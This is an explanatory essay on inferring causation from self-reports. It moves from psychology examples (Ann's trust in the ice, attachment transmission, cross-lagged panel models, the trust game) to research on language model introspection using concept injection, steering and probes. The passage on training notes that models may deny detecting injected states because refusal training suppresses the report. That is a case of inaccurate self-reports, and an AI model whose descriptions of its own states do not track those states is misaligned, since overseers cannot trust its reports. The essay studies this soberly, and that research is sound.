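Borsboom answers that a construct like general intelligence only records where people stand relative to one another. If John's position is 1 on the standard scale, 84% of people are below him. He would move to 0 if he became less intelligent, or if everyone else became more intelligent by one standard deviation on average. His test result would fall relative to other people's in either case, even though John himself changes only in the first. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, but he could have ridden the same race and lost it if somebody else had ridden faster.

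Borsboom admits he doesn't find this reading of psychological models plausible or desirable. People who look for genes for intelligence, or study whether a drug relieves depression, want to know about causes inside a person. His reply shows that Weinberger's conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, but the reply works only for constructs that are positions in a ranking.

Borsboom contrasts intelligence with smoking, since John would still be a smoker if he were the last person on Earth. Ann's belief is like smoking in this respect, because whatever her neighbours believe, she can believe that the ice will hold. Weinberger's argument therefore seems to apply to beliefs. If trusting the ice causes people in the village to cross, it must cause some particular people to cross. But we can't tell from the argument who they are, and Ann may not be one of them.

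To find out whether Ann's confidence in the ice affects her route, her friend would have to ask her each morning through the winter how sure she is, and watch which way she goes. If Ann starts to cross when she grows more confident and stops when she grows less so, that is evidence that it does. It isn't proof, because a hard frost that makes her trust the ice may also make the path too slippery to use.

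## What it shows that one thing came first

If Ann's friend asks before each morning's walk how sure she is, that walk can't have shaped her answer, as it could if the friend waited until Ann was on the far bank. The order matters because a cause must occur before its effect. This requirement, called temporal precedence, is one of Edwards and Bagozzi's four conditions for a causal claim. The others are distinctness, correlation and the lack of a better rival explanation.

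When two things vary together, and not by coincidence, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Knowing which came first rules out only that the later event caused the earlier one. A barometer falls before a storm, but low air pressure causes both. The low pressure is a confounder, a third factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Similarly, Ann may say "It will hold" at eight o'clock because she has already decided to cross at nine. Her decision would then have caused both the remark and the crossing.

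The order of two scores may also differ from the order of the states behind them. Suppose a friend asks Ann about the ice on Monday, and she says she doubts it. On Tuesday she goes round it. Tuesday's walk can't have caused Monday's doubt. But Ann may have gone round the ice out of habit for ten years and concluded from the habit that she doesn't trust it. The habit would then have caused the doubt, even though her friend recorded the doubt first. Monday's answer also doesn't show when the doubt began. It could be years old, or Ann could have formed it when her friend asked.

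Some philosophers deny that a cause has to come first. In Kant's example, a lead ball resting on a cushion causes the hollow beneath it, though the ball's pressure and the hollow exist at the same time. We can still tell which is the cause, because putting the ball on a smooth cushion makes a hollow, while a hollow doesn't produce a ball. Edwards and Bagozzi accept that an effect can follow its cause almost instantly, but insist on some minimal interval. Ann's belief might, like the ball, exist at the same time as its effect, if her trust in the ice keeps her walking all the way across.

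This dispute makes little difference to most research, which needs only the weaker claim that a cause never comes after its effect. It matters more when two states exist at the same time and neither clearly began first. Researchers then need a test like Kant's, in which they change one state and see whether the other changes too.

### Timing a state that nobody can see

Ann's friend can note when Ann answers a question, but not when she makes up her mind. Researchers have the same difficulty with any hidden state, and Edwards and Bagozzi suggest using experiments to control the order. For example, giving people a switch that stops an electric shock increases their sense of control. If researchers hand over the switch and then ask people how much control they feel, their sense of control should change before they rate it.

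The experimenters know when they handed over the switch and when people answered. But to conclude that a sense of control affects the answers, they have to assume that the switch changed people's sense of control in between. Some people might say they felt in control only because that seems the right thing to say after being handed a switch.

Suppose Ann's friend drills a hole, shows her that the ice is 20 centimetres thick, and hears her say that it will hold. Ann may have thought so all week, or she may still have doubts and not want to argue with a ruler. Offering her a bet would help, since few people are polite enough to lose money over it, but the bet is another response and the friend still can't see the belief. (With a language model, researchers can change the internal state directly by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations.)

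### Interviews before the birth

Attachment research includes an unusually clear case of one thing coming first. Main and colleagues interviewed the parents about five years after observing the infants, so the infants might have influenced what their parents said. A mother whose baby turned away at every reunion might come to talk differently about closeness, including with her own mother.

Five of the studies that van IJzendoorn combined avoided this problem by interviewing parents before the birth. The researchers observed the infants about a year and a half later. When they sorted each parent and each infant into one of three categories, 69% of 389 pairs matched, compared with 70% of all 661 pairs. The 661 include the 389, so a fairer comparison is with the other 272, of which about 71% matched. About 45% of pairs would match by chance.

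If the infants had created the match by changing their parents, the figure for interviews before the birth should have been close to 45%. Infants may still affect their parents' later answers a little, but this can't be the main source of the match. The order is also more certain here than at the pond, where Ann's habit may have formed before her doubt. An infant can't have a way of greeting its mother before it is born.

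Van IJzendoorn suggests that parents pass on a more or less open way of communicating about feelings, and cites these studies as support. The studies are evidence against the baby's behavior influencing how the parent talks. But parents also pass on genes, and a couple who are short of money before the birth will often still be short a year later. Genes or a lack of money could affect both how a parent talks and how the baby behaves.

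An interview during pregnancy doesn't show when the mother's state of mind began. She might have had it since childhood or acquired it after marrying happily. *Of the Way We Are* (van IJzendoorn, 1995) describes a study of 30 adolescents in which 77% had the same classification, secure or insecure, at age one and in an interview at 17. In a similar study of 50 people, the figure was 70%. But in a German study of 44 adolescents, security in infancy didn't significantly predict security at 16, and those whose parents had divorced or become dangerously ill were more often insecure. So we can't treat a mother's interview as a record of how secure she was as a baby.

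### The transmission gap

If a mother's state of mind does affect her baby's attachment, the obvious route is through how she treats the baby. A mother who can think calmly about needing comfort may be quicker to notice when her baby needs it. Van IJzendoorn estimated how much of the link this explains. In ten samples, parents' security in the interview correlated at 0.34 with how sensitively they responded to their children. An earlier review had found a correlation of 0.32 between mothers' sensitivity and children's security. The total correlation between the parent's interview and the infant's attachment was 0.47. If Z stands for everything that doesn't pass through sensitivity, then

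(0.34 × 0.32) + Z = 0.47

Z = 0.47 − 0.11 = 0.36

Sensitivity therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the link. Researchers call the rest the "transmission gap". Van IJzendoorn notes that the 0.32 correlation between sensitivity and attachment may be too low, but even if it were 0.40, the gap would still be 0.33.

Z is only what is left after a subtraction, so it isn't necessarily the strength of a second influence. Some of it may be parenting that the ratings miss, such as how a mother and baby respond to each other's facial expressions. Some may come from errors in the ratings. If a short observation measured a mother's usual sensitivity with a reliability of 0.5, correcting for this would double the contribution of sensitivity to 0.22 and reduce Z to 0.25. Z would also include any effects of shared genes and circumstances. These aren't effects of the parent's state of mind, so if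 they exist, the 0.47 overstates the parent's total influence.

The equation also treats the whole correlation of 0.32 as an effect of sensitivity. But sensitive parents are more likely to have a secure state of mind, so if that affects infants in other ways too, it accounts for part of the 0.32. Writing Y for the effect of sensitivity alone, both of these should hold:

0.47 = Z + 0.34 × Y

0.32 = Y + 0.34 × Z

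Solving gives Y ≈ 0.18 and Z ≈ 0.41, so the gap calculated from van IJzendoorn's own figures is slightly larger than the one he reported.

The link itself has turned out to be weaker than it first appeared. *Narrowing the transmission gap* (2016) reviewed 95 samples and found a correlation of 0.31 between the parent's security and the child's. Verhage, Schuengel and colleagues (2017), in *Failing the duck test*, explain that this figure comes from 83 samples, and give separate results for some of them:

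| Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 18 samples combined in 1995 | 0.47 |
| 83 samples combined in 2016 | 0.31 |
| 44 of these from the most recent decade | 0.26 |
| 43 of these that were unpublished | 0.25 |
| 27 that were both recent and unpublished | 0.21 |

In 1995, van IJzendoorn calculated that it would take 1,087 new studies with null results to make the link statistically insignificant, and he concluded that unpublished studies were not a concern. The link has held up, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in children's security, compared with 22% in the original estimate. If the other two correlations were unchanged, Z would now be 0.20. The 2016 review also found that sensitivity still didn't explain the whole link, although the gap was narrower in more recent studies.

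Verhage, Fearon and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Ecological Constraints on the Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment*, reanalysed data on 4,396 parent-child pairs and found a correlation of 0.29 between parents' and children's attachment. The correlation was weaker in families living under risk conditions. Circumstances therefore seem to affect how closely children's attachment resembles their parents', though this doesn't show whether circumstances also create some of the resemblance.

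### Could shared genes explain the link?

Genes can explain why secure parents have secure infants only if they affect the infants' attachment as well as the parents' interviews. Twin studies can test this. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of it on average, so if genes affect identical twins' attachment, it should be more alike than fraternal twins'. Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn (2016), in *Attachment, Parenting, and Genetics*, report that most twin studies of infants and preschoolers found no such difference. About half of the variation in security came from influences twins in a family share, and the rest from measurement error and influences they don't share. These studies were few and rather small, so genes may still have a modest effect.

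The results differ for older children. In the largest study that Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn describe, of 551 pairs of 15-year-old twins, genes accounted for about 40% of the variation, and the family environment that twins share accounted for almost none. In *Heritability of children's Secure Base Script Knowledge in middle childhood*, Runze, Witte and colleagues (2024) asked 415 pairs of twins aged 8 to 11 to tell stories about upsetting events, such as meeting a scary dog. The researchers scored how much the child in the story sought and received comfort. The scores correlated at 0.38 in identical twins and 0.24 in fraternal twins.

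Doubling the difference between those correlations gives a rough estimate of the genetic share, here 28%. Runze and colleagues' preferred model, which leaves out the shared environment, gives 38%. But a model that left out genes instead didn't fit significantly worse than one that included both, so the evidence is less decisive than the 38% suggests. Differences in verbal ability don't seem to explain the result, since allowing for them only reduced the estimate from 38% to 35%.

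Even if a shared upbringing has no visible effect at 15, it may have mattered earlier. Verhage and colleagues give the example of children who live with a smoker. Suppose the shared home accounts for half of the differences in how much smoke they breathe, and exposure to smoke correlates at 0.30 with lung function years later. The home then adds only 0.5 × 0.30², or about 0.05, to the correlation between twins' lung function. Most twin studies would miss an effect that small, even though the smoke did cause harm.

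Foster families provide a more direct test, because the parent and child are usually unrelated. Dozier (2001), in *Attachment for infants in foster care*, studied 50 foster mothers and the babies placed with them between birth and 20 months of age. In 72% of pairs, both were secure or both were insecure, close to van IJzendoorn's 75%. Babies who had arrived late matched their foster mothers as well as those who had arrived early. Shared genes can't easily explain this agreement. But with only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Matches could also arise if agencies tended to place easier babies with more secure foster mothers.

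Later results have been mixed. The review *Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma* cites a meta-analysis in which the link depended on whether the parent and child were biologically related. If unrelated pairs match less often, shared genes are one possible reason. Another is that many fostered children have lived with other carers, who may still affect what the children expect from adults.

*Foster mothers' attachment styles and children's attachment security in middle childhood* reports that foster mothers' attachment accounted for about 11% of the variation in children's security in a Turkish sample, which is similar to the link in biological families. But the study relied on the children's own reports and sorted the mothers into different categories from those of the Adult Attachment Interview. The interview agrees only weakly with self-reported attachment style, so this may be a different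 link that happens to be about as strong.

Genes might also work through intelligence. The psychologists Del Giudice and Haltigan suggested in 2023 that intelligence affects attachment in both parents and children, so inheriting it could make them seem to share a state of mind. Runze, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues tested this idea in Dutch families with twins (*Intergenerational transmission of attachment*, 2025). They scored each person on many DNA variants associated with intelligence. A secure upbringing might raise a child's IQ, but it can't raise this score, because DNA is fixed at conception.

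The DNA scores didn't predict how secure the parents' or the children's stories were. This is weak evidence for or against Del Giudice and Haltigan's idea, because such scores explain at most about 7% of the differences in measured intelligence. The parents' and children's attachment scores also correlated at only 0.02, so there was almost no link for intelligence to explain. The infant twin studies and Dozier's foster families are better evidence on genes, and they make it unlikely that genes produce most of the link in infancy. They don't rule out a smaller genetic contribution, and the twin studies don't rule out money troubles or other circumstances that a family shares.

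### Following the same people over time

Few researchers can measure one state before the other could have existed. More often, they measure both states on several occasions and see which one better predicts later changes in the other. The usual statistical method is the cross-lagged panel model. Suppose researchers ask Ann's neighbours on two different days how confident they are in the ice, and record how far out they walk. The model uses two equations:

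distance₂ = a × distance₁ + b × confidence₁ + error

confidence₂ = c × confidence₁ + d × distance₁ + error

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two days. Including distance₁ in the first equation is meant to account for the fact that people who walked far on the first day will probably do so again. The researchers then compare b and d, the "cross-lagged" effects. If b is large and d is small, they may conclude that confidence affects how far people walk, and not the other way round.

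Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, show that the method can produce spurious results when people differ in stable ways. Suppose each neighbour has a usual level of confidence and a usual walking distance, and varies around both at random. Confident neighbours tend to walk further, perhaps because their parents encouraged both confidence and walking. But changes in a neighbour's confidence don't affect how far they walk, or the reverse.

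Suppose that confidence on the two days correlates at 0.8 and distance at 0.4, and that confidence correlates with distance at 0.28, whether researchers measure them on the same day or on different days. In standard units, the model then gives

b = (0.28 − 0.4 × 0.28) / (1 − 0.28²) = 0.18

d = (0.28 − 0.8 × 0.28) / (1 − 0.28²) = 0.06

Confidence appears to affect distance three times as strongly as distance affects confidence, even though neither affects the other. The distance someone walks on one day is an imprecise measure of how far they usually walk, so controlling for it leaves some of the stable difference between neighbours unexplained. Confidence₁ predicts part of that remaining difference. The effect of confidence on distance looks larger only because distance varies more from day to day than confidence does.

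The results can therefore mislead researchers about whether an effect exists and which effect is stronger. Hamaker and colleagues add that even the sign of an effect may be wrong. For instance, people who skate a lot may generally trust the ice more, while each of them trusts it less after a long day of skating has worn it down.

Their alternative model estimates each person's usual levels separately, then tests whether someone who is more confident than usual on one day walks further than usual on the next. In the invented example, it would correctly find no effect. The model normally requires at least three rounds of measurement, because two make it hard to distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary change. Some researchers still defend the older method for common psychological questions, but *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* disputes their defense.

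Separating stable differences from changes removes some confounders, such as what the neighbours' parents taught them, if the effect of that teaching stays constant. It can't remove confounders that change from day to day, such as a hard frost that makes Ann trust the ice and also makes the path slippery.

### Changing a belief from outside

Researchers can deal with such confounders by randomly changing the supposed cause. Economists have done this with beliefs in the trust game. One player, the trustor, decides how much money to send to another, the trustee, who then decides how much to send back. Trustors who expect more back may send more, but generous people may both send more and expect others to be as generous as they are. Asking trustors what they expect before they send anything wouldn't rule out this second explanation.

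In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) altered the amount that trustees sent back. An earlier version with the same title explains that a random process determined the change and that only the trustor received information about it. The change is an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

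Suppose that trustors who learn of an increase expect €6 back on average and send €5, while those who learn of a decrease expect €4 and send €4. Then

effect of belief on action = difference in amount sent / difference in amount expected

= (5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.5

Each extra euro that trustors expect leads them to send 50 cents more. Generosity can't explain the difference, because random assignment makes the two groups about equally generous on average. Random errors in the stated beliefs, such as people giving slightly different answers each time, also tend to cancel out. Costa-Gomes and colleagues used this method and found that beliefs had a statistically significant effect on actions.

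The method still depends on the news affecting what trustors send only by changing what they expect. If they took news of an increase as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to send more, the calculation would overstate the effect of their beliefs. Randomising the news can't rule this out, because trustors who received news of an increase would also receive the hint.

The same calculation gives a rough check on whether parents' sensitivity affects their infants' attachment. Van IJzendoorn cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which programmes for parents raised their sensitivity by an average of 0.58 standard deviations and their children's security by 0.17. If the programmes affected security only through sensitivity, the effect of sensitivity would be 0.17 / 0.58, or about 0.29. This is close to the ordinary correlation between sensitivity and security, which is 0.32. However, the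 averages of 0.58 and 0.17 may not come from exactly the same studies.

Short programmes that focused on parents' behaviour worked better, raising children's security by 0.48 standard deviations. If half of the children would have been secure anyway, roughly 68 in 100 would be secure after these programmes, compared with 57 in 100 for all the programmes together. This is good evidence that parents' behaviour affects attachment, but much weaker evidence that their state of mind does, because a mother can learn to respond to her baby's signals without changing how she thinks about her own childhood. To test the effect of state of mind, researchers would need a treatment that changed how mothers think about their childhoods, and would have to show that it didn't help their babies in some other way.

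## Language models: whether a self-report depends on the state it describes

In the trust game, Costa-Gomes and colleagues could change what trustors expected only indirectly, by giving them news. Researchers who study language models can change an internal state directly, then see whether the model's description of itself changes too. (A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models.)

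Researchers have good reason to check whether a language model's self-report depends on the state it describes. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I'm curious about this." People have written many sentences like that, and a model that learned from them can produce one whatever is going on inside it. Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, which may also teach it to claim or deny having feelings. If the model would write the sentence just as often without any state resembling curiosity as with one, the sentence is no evidence that it has such a state.

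A self-report can be true but uninformative because it doesn't depend on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models. If the model says this only because it was trained to, it would say the same thing even if it had a different design.

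### Reading and changing a model's state

Researchers with access to a language model can record every number it computes, whereas nobody can directly observe Ann's opinion of the ice. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. OLMo 3 32B, for example, has 64 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token. The activations aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

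One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. Another is steering, where the direction that researchers add is a list of numbers of the same length as the activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Lindsey found a direction for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes the model more likely to talk about bread. Lindsey calls the technique concept injection.

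Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's own answers. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a direction to the activations for one of them, and asked which one they had altered. Early in the model's training, the probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model picked it only 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Information can therefore be present in a model's activations long before the model learns to report it.

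A correct report may not require much self-knowledge. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. The altered sentence seems to leave an obvious trace, and a model that has learned to detect this trace might be unable to report anything else about itself.

### Criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Two of these are that the description is accurate and that it depends causally on the state, so that it would have changed to match if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer out of habit meets the first of these two criteria but not the second. In Edwards and Bagozzi's terms, a report that meets both is a reflective measure of the state.

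The state must also influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that researchers steer towards one subject may write several sentences about it and then remark that it seems obsessed, but anyone who read those sentences could have said the same. Ann's friend has this problem when she asks Ann about the ice after Ann has crossed it, because Ann may be inferring her answer from the fact that she crossed.

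Finally, the description must come from a representation of the state, not just from the state itself. Suppose researchers steer a model towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then write "love" because the steering makes that word likely. The answer would be correct even if the model had not represented, before writing the word, that it was thinking about love.

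Lindsey tests for such a representation indirectly, by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An impulse to write "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so the model has to do something more with the impulse before it gives that answer.

### The concept-injection experiment

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations. He then asked whether they detected one and, if so, what it was about. The thoughts were activation directions for 50 random words, such as "bread", "dust" and "secrecy". A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition was meant to stop a model from learning about the injection by reading its own answer.

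Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the models Anthropic had released to the public claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If the true rate of false alarms were as high as 3%, a model would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100 trials. Even at that rate, a claim to detect a thought would be nearly seven times as likely with an injection as without one (0.20 / 0.03). But the model fails on about 80% of the trials with an injection, so a "no" is about 0.8 times as likely with an injection as without one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

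To check whether an injection just makes a model answer "yes" more often, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions with the answer "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it write about the injected concept, such as bread. When the model was invited to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

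The result depends on the question. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses looked like real detections.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people explained choices they hadn't made. He gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say the word, it usually called it an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into its activations for the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the word had appeared didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier activations, although its stated reason was false.

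### Detection without identification

Other researchers have repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large models on 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested several versions of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, mostly on 500 concepts.

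| Model | Claims to detect a thought after an injection | Also names the right concept | Claims to detect one without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 54% | Up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Up to 32% | Up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 11% | 5% | 0% |
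| The same, with refusals suppressed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| The same, before assistant training | About 40% | – | 42% |

The researchers injected thoughts at different layers and strengths, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Doubling the injection strength, for instance, raised ordinary Gemma's detection rate from 11% to about 39%. The bottom row shows why false alarms matter. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected, so its claims were no evidence that a thought was there.

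The models Lederman and Mahowald tested detected that a concept had been injected far more often than they could name it. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, as when someone who can't quite remember "trumpet" says "trombone". Instead, the guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept.

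Qwen's correct answers may come from steering rather than from any insight into which concept the researchers injected. Its wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into its response. Its correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for one of the injection layers. The steering may have pulled the response towards the concept gradually. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering as soon as Qwen began to respond, it detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers.

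Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice an effect and make up its cause. A report from Qwen that it detects a thought about an apple is good evidence that a thought was injected, but almost no evidence that the thought was about apples.

Their control questions weaken even the evidence of detection. At many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into itself. At the other layers, it still sometimes gave absurd answers. In one setting, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections into itself, so a tendency to say "yes" may explain some of the effect but not all of it.

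### Unusual prompts and altered activations

The models might also be detecting something more general than an injection. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection contain anything unusual, so a model that detects only that something is odd will do as well as one that detects that somebody has changed its activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from one introduced by the prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged but added an instruction to the prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had often detected real injections, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But when their only choices were an injection and no injection, they often called the manipulated prompts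 injections too.

Adding "the prompt has been manipulated" to the list of answers didn't solve the problem. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment isn't evidence that a model monitors its own activations. That seems right, but their results don't show that the models lack access to their states. A strange prompt also changes the activations, and Singh and colleagues accept that a model could represent its own states without knowing what produced them. Similarly, a person can know that they feel dizzy without knowing whether an illness or a fairground ride caused it. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because researchers outside Anthropic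 can't alter those models' activations.

They also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to detect their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it processed sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They sorted the sentences into two groups according to the activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, which made it look as if it could access its own activations.

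Singh and colleagues gave the same task to classifiers that received only the numbers representing the words before the model processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers used labels that depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The model had probably learned which sentences go together, which any reader could learn.

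Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on something closer to belief. They gave models false claims that contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, and asked the models to predict which of three levels each measurement would fall into. For the strength of the true answer, Gemma was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. Gemma's predictions therefore don't show that they depended on how strongly its activations favoured the true answer.

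### What happens inside the model

In a language model, researchers can trace how a state leads to a report, which psychologists usually can't do in people. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a list of ten labelled tokens. They either injected a concept into the activations for one token or left all the activations unchanged, then asked the model to answer with the label of the altered token, or "none" if there wasn't one. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

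On average, the models picked the right token in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. These rates are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the rates for a typical concept would be lower.

To find out which parts of a model produced the answer, Zou and colleagues ran the same text with and without an injection and swapped some of the internal results between the two runs. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers mostly affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer mostly affected which token it chose.

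In one test, the gate heads received the results of an injection at one token, and the router heads received those of an injection at a different token. The models chose the router heads' token 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' token 3% to 5% of the time. But when the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal state, the models often answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have the information it needs for a correct report and still not give one.

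Macar and colleagues found a similar arrangement in different components of Gemma 3 27B. Some of the model's features promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features that each provide a little evidence of a change, and together these suppress the default. The mechanism was much weaker before the model was trained as an assistant. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

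Training can also suppress correct reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, the model's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, with false alarms in 7% of trials. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model usually denied an injection even though its middle layers showed clear signs of having detected it. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial may therefore reflect its training or the prompt more than its state.

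Zou and colleagues also tested whether their models would react to any disturbance. When they replaced the concepts with random directions of the same size, the models picked the right token less than 7% of the time and reported injections no more often than when nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But they had kept the concepts that worked best and made no such selection among the random directions, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random directions in 9 of 100 trials when he made them much stronger.

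The models in these experiments seem more sensitive to some changes than to others. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can rarely name the change, since a system can respond to some things and not others without identifying any of them, as a smoke alarm does.

It is harder to tell whether a model represents its own state, as Lindsey's last criterion requires. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold. The rule would be reliable, and its message would depend on the state through an internal route, but nothing in it would represent the state as its own. Zou and colleagues' random directions count against a rule based only on size. Zou and colleagues argue that the gate heads are indirect evidence of such a representation, because these heads control whether the information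 reaches the answer. However, a more complicated rule could also have a gate.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

An injection leaves the text unchanged, so someone who reads only the prompt can't tell that it happened. Reports about more ordinary matters need a comparison with an observer, as Nisbett and Wilson argued for people. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison by training two models to predict the behaviour of one of them.

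Binder and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of its response would be. They trained it on many examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, by 17 percentage points. They also changed some models' behaviour with further training that included no questions about the models themselves. The models' predictions tended to change to match their new behaviour.

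This looks like privileged access, since GPT-4o had studied Llama's behaviour and still predicted it less accurately than Llama did. But Llama might just have worked out its response internally and then reported the second character. Binder and colleagues suggest this explanation and call it self-simulation. A person can likewise predict what they would say about the ice by silently considering the ice, without learning why they would say it. The models also failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write.

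A second model might predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself does, if the two were similar enough. Similarly, a close sibling might predict Ann better than a stranger who had studied her for years. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a study of models' judgements about language, in which similarity between models largely explained why each was better at predicting itself. GPT-4o may have done worse at predicting Llama partly because the two work differently.

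### Reporting trained preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models about the reasons for their choices. The method resembles the one in Morris and colleagues' study of how people choose homes, and Morris also worked on *Self-Interpretability*. But Plunkett and colleagues could first give their models new preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who was buying a flat and a Thor who was choosing a refrigerator. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used a fresh set of the models' choices to work out the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate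 conversations to report those weights.

The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When versions of the models without this training answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense about flats. They also weren't inferring the weights from visible choices, because the choices and the reports were in different conversations. After the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

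So the training that changed the models' choices also changed their reports to match. But this doesn't show that the weights behind the choices caused the reports, because the examples might have separately taught the models how to choose and how to describe Macbeth's taste. That would be the "spurious" structure in Edwards and Bagozzi's list. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect.

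Using steering to change the weights inside a trained model, with no further training, would help separate these possibilities. If the choices changed and the reports didn't, the reports would have to come from something other than those weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes a related test that looks for computations a model uses both to make a decision and to describe it.

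### A stricter definition and the temperature test

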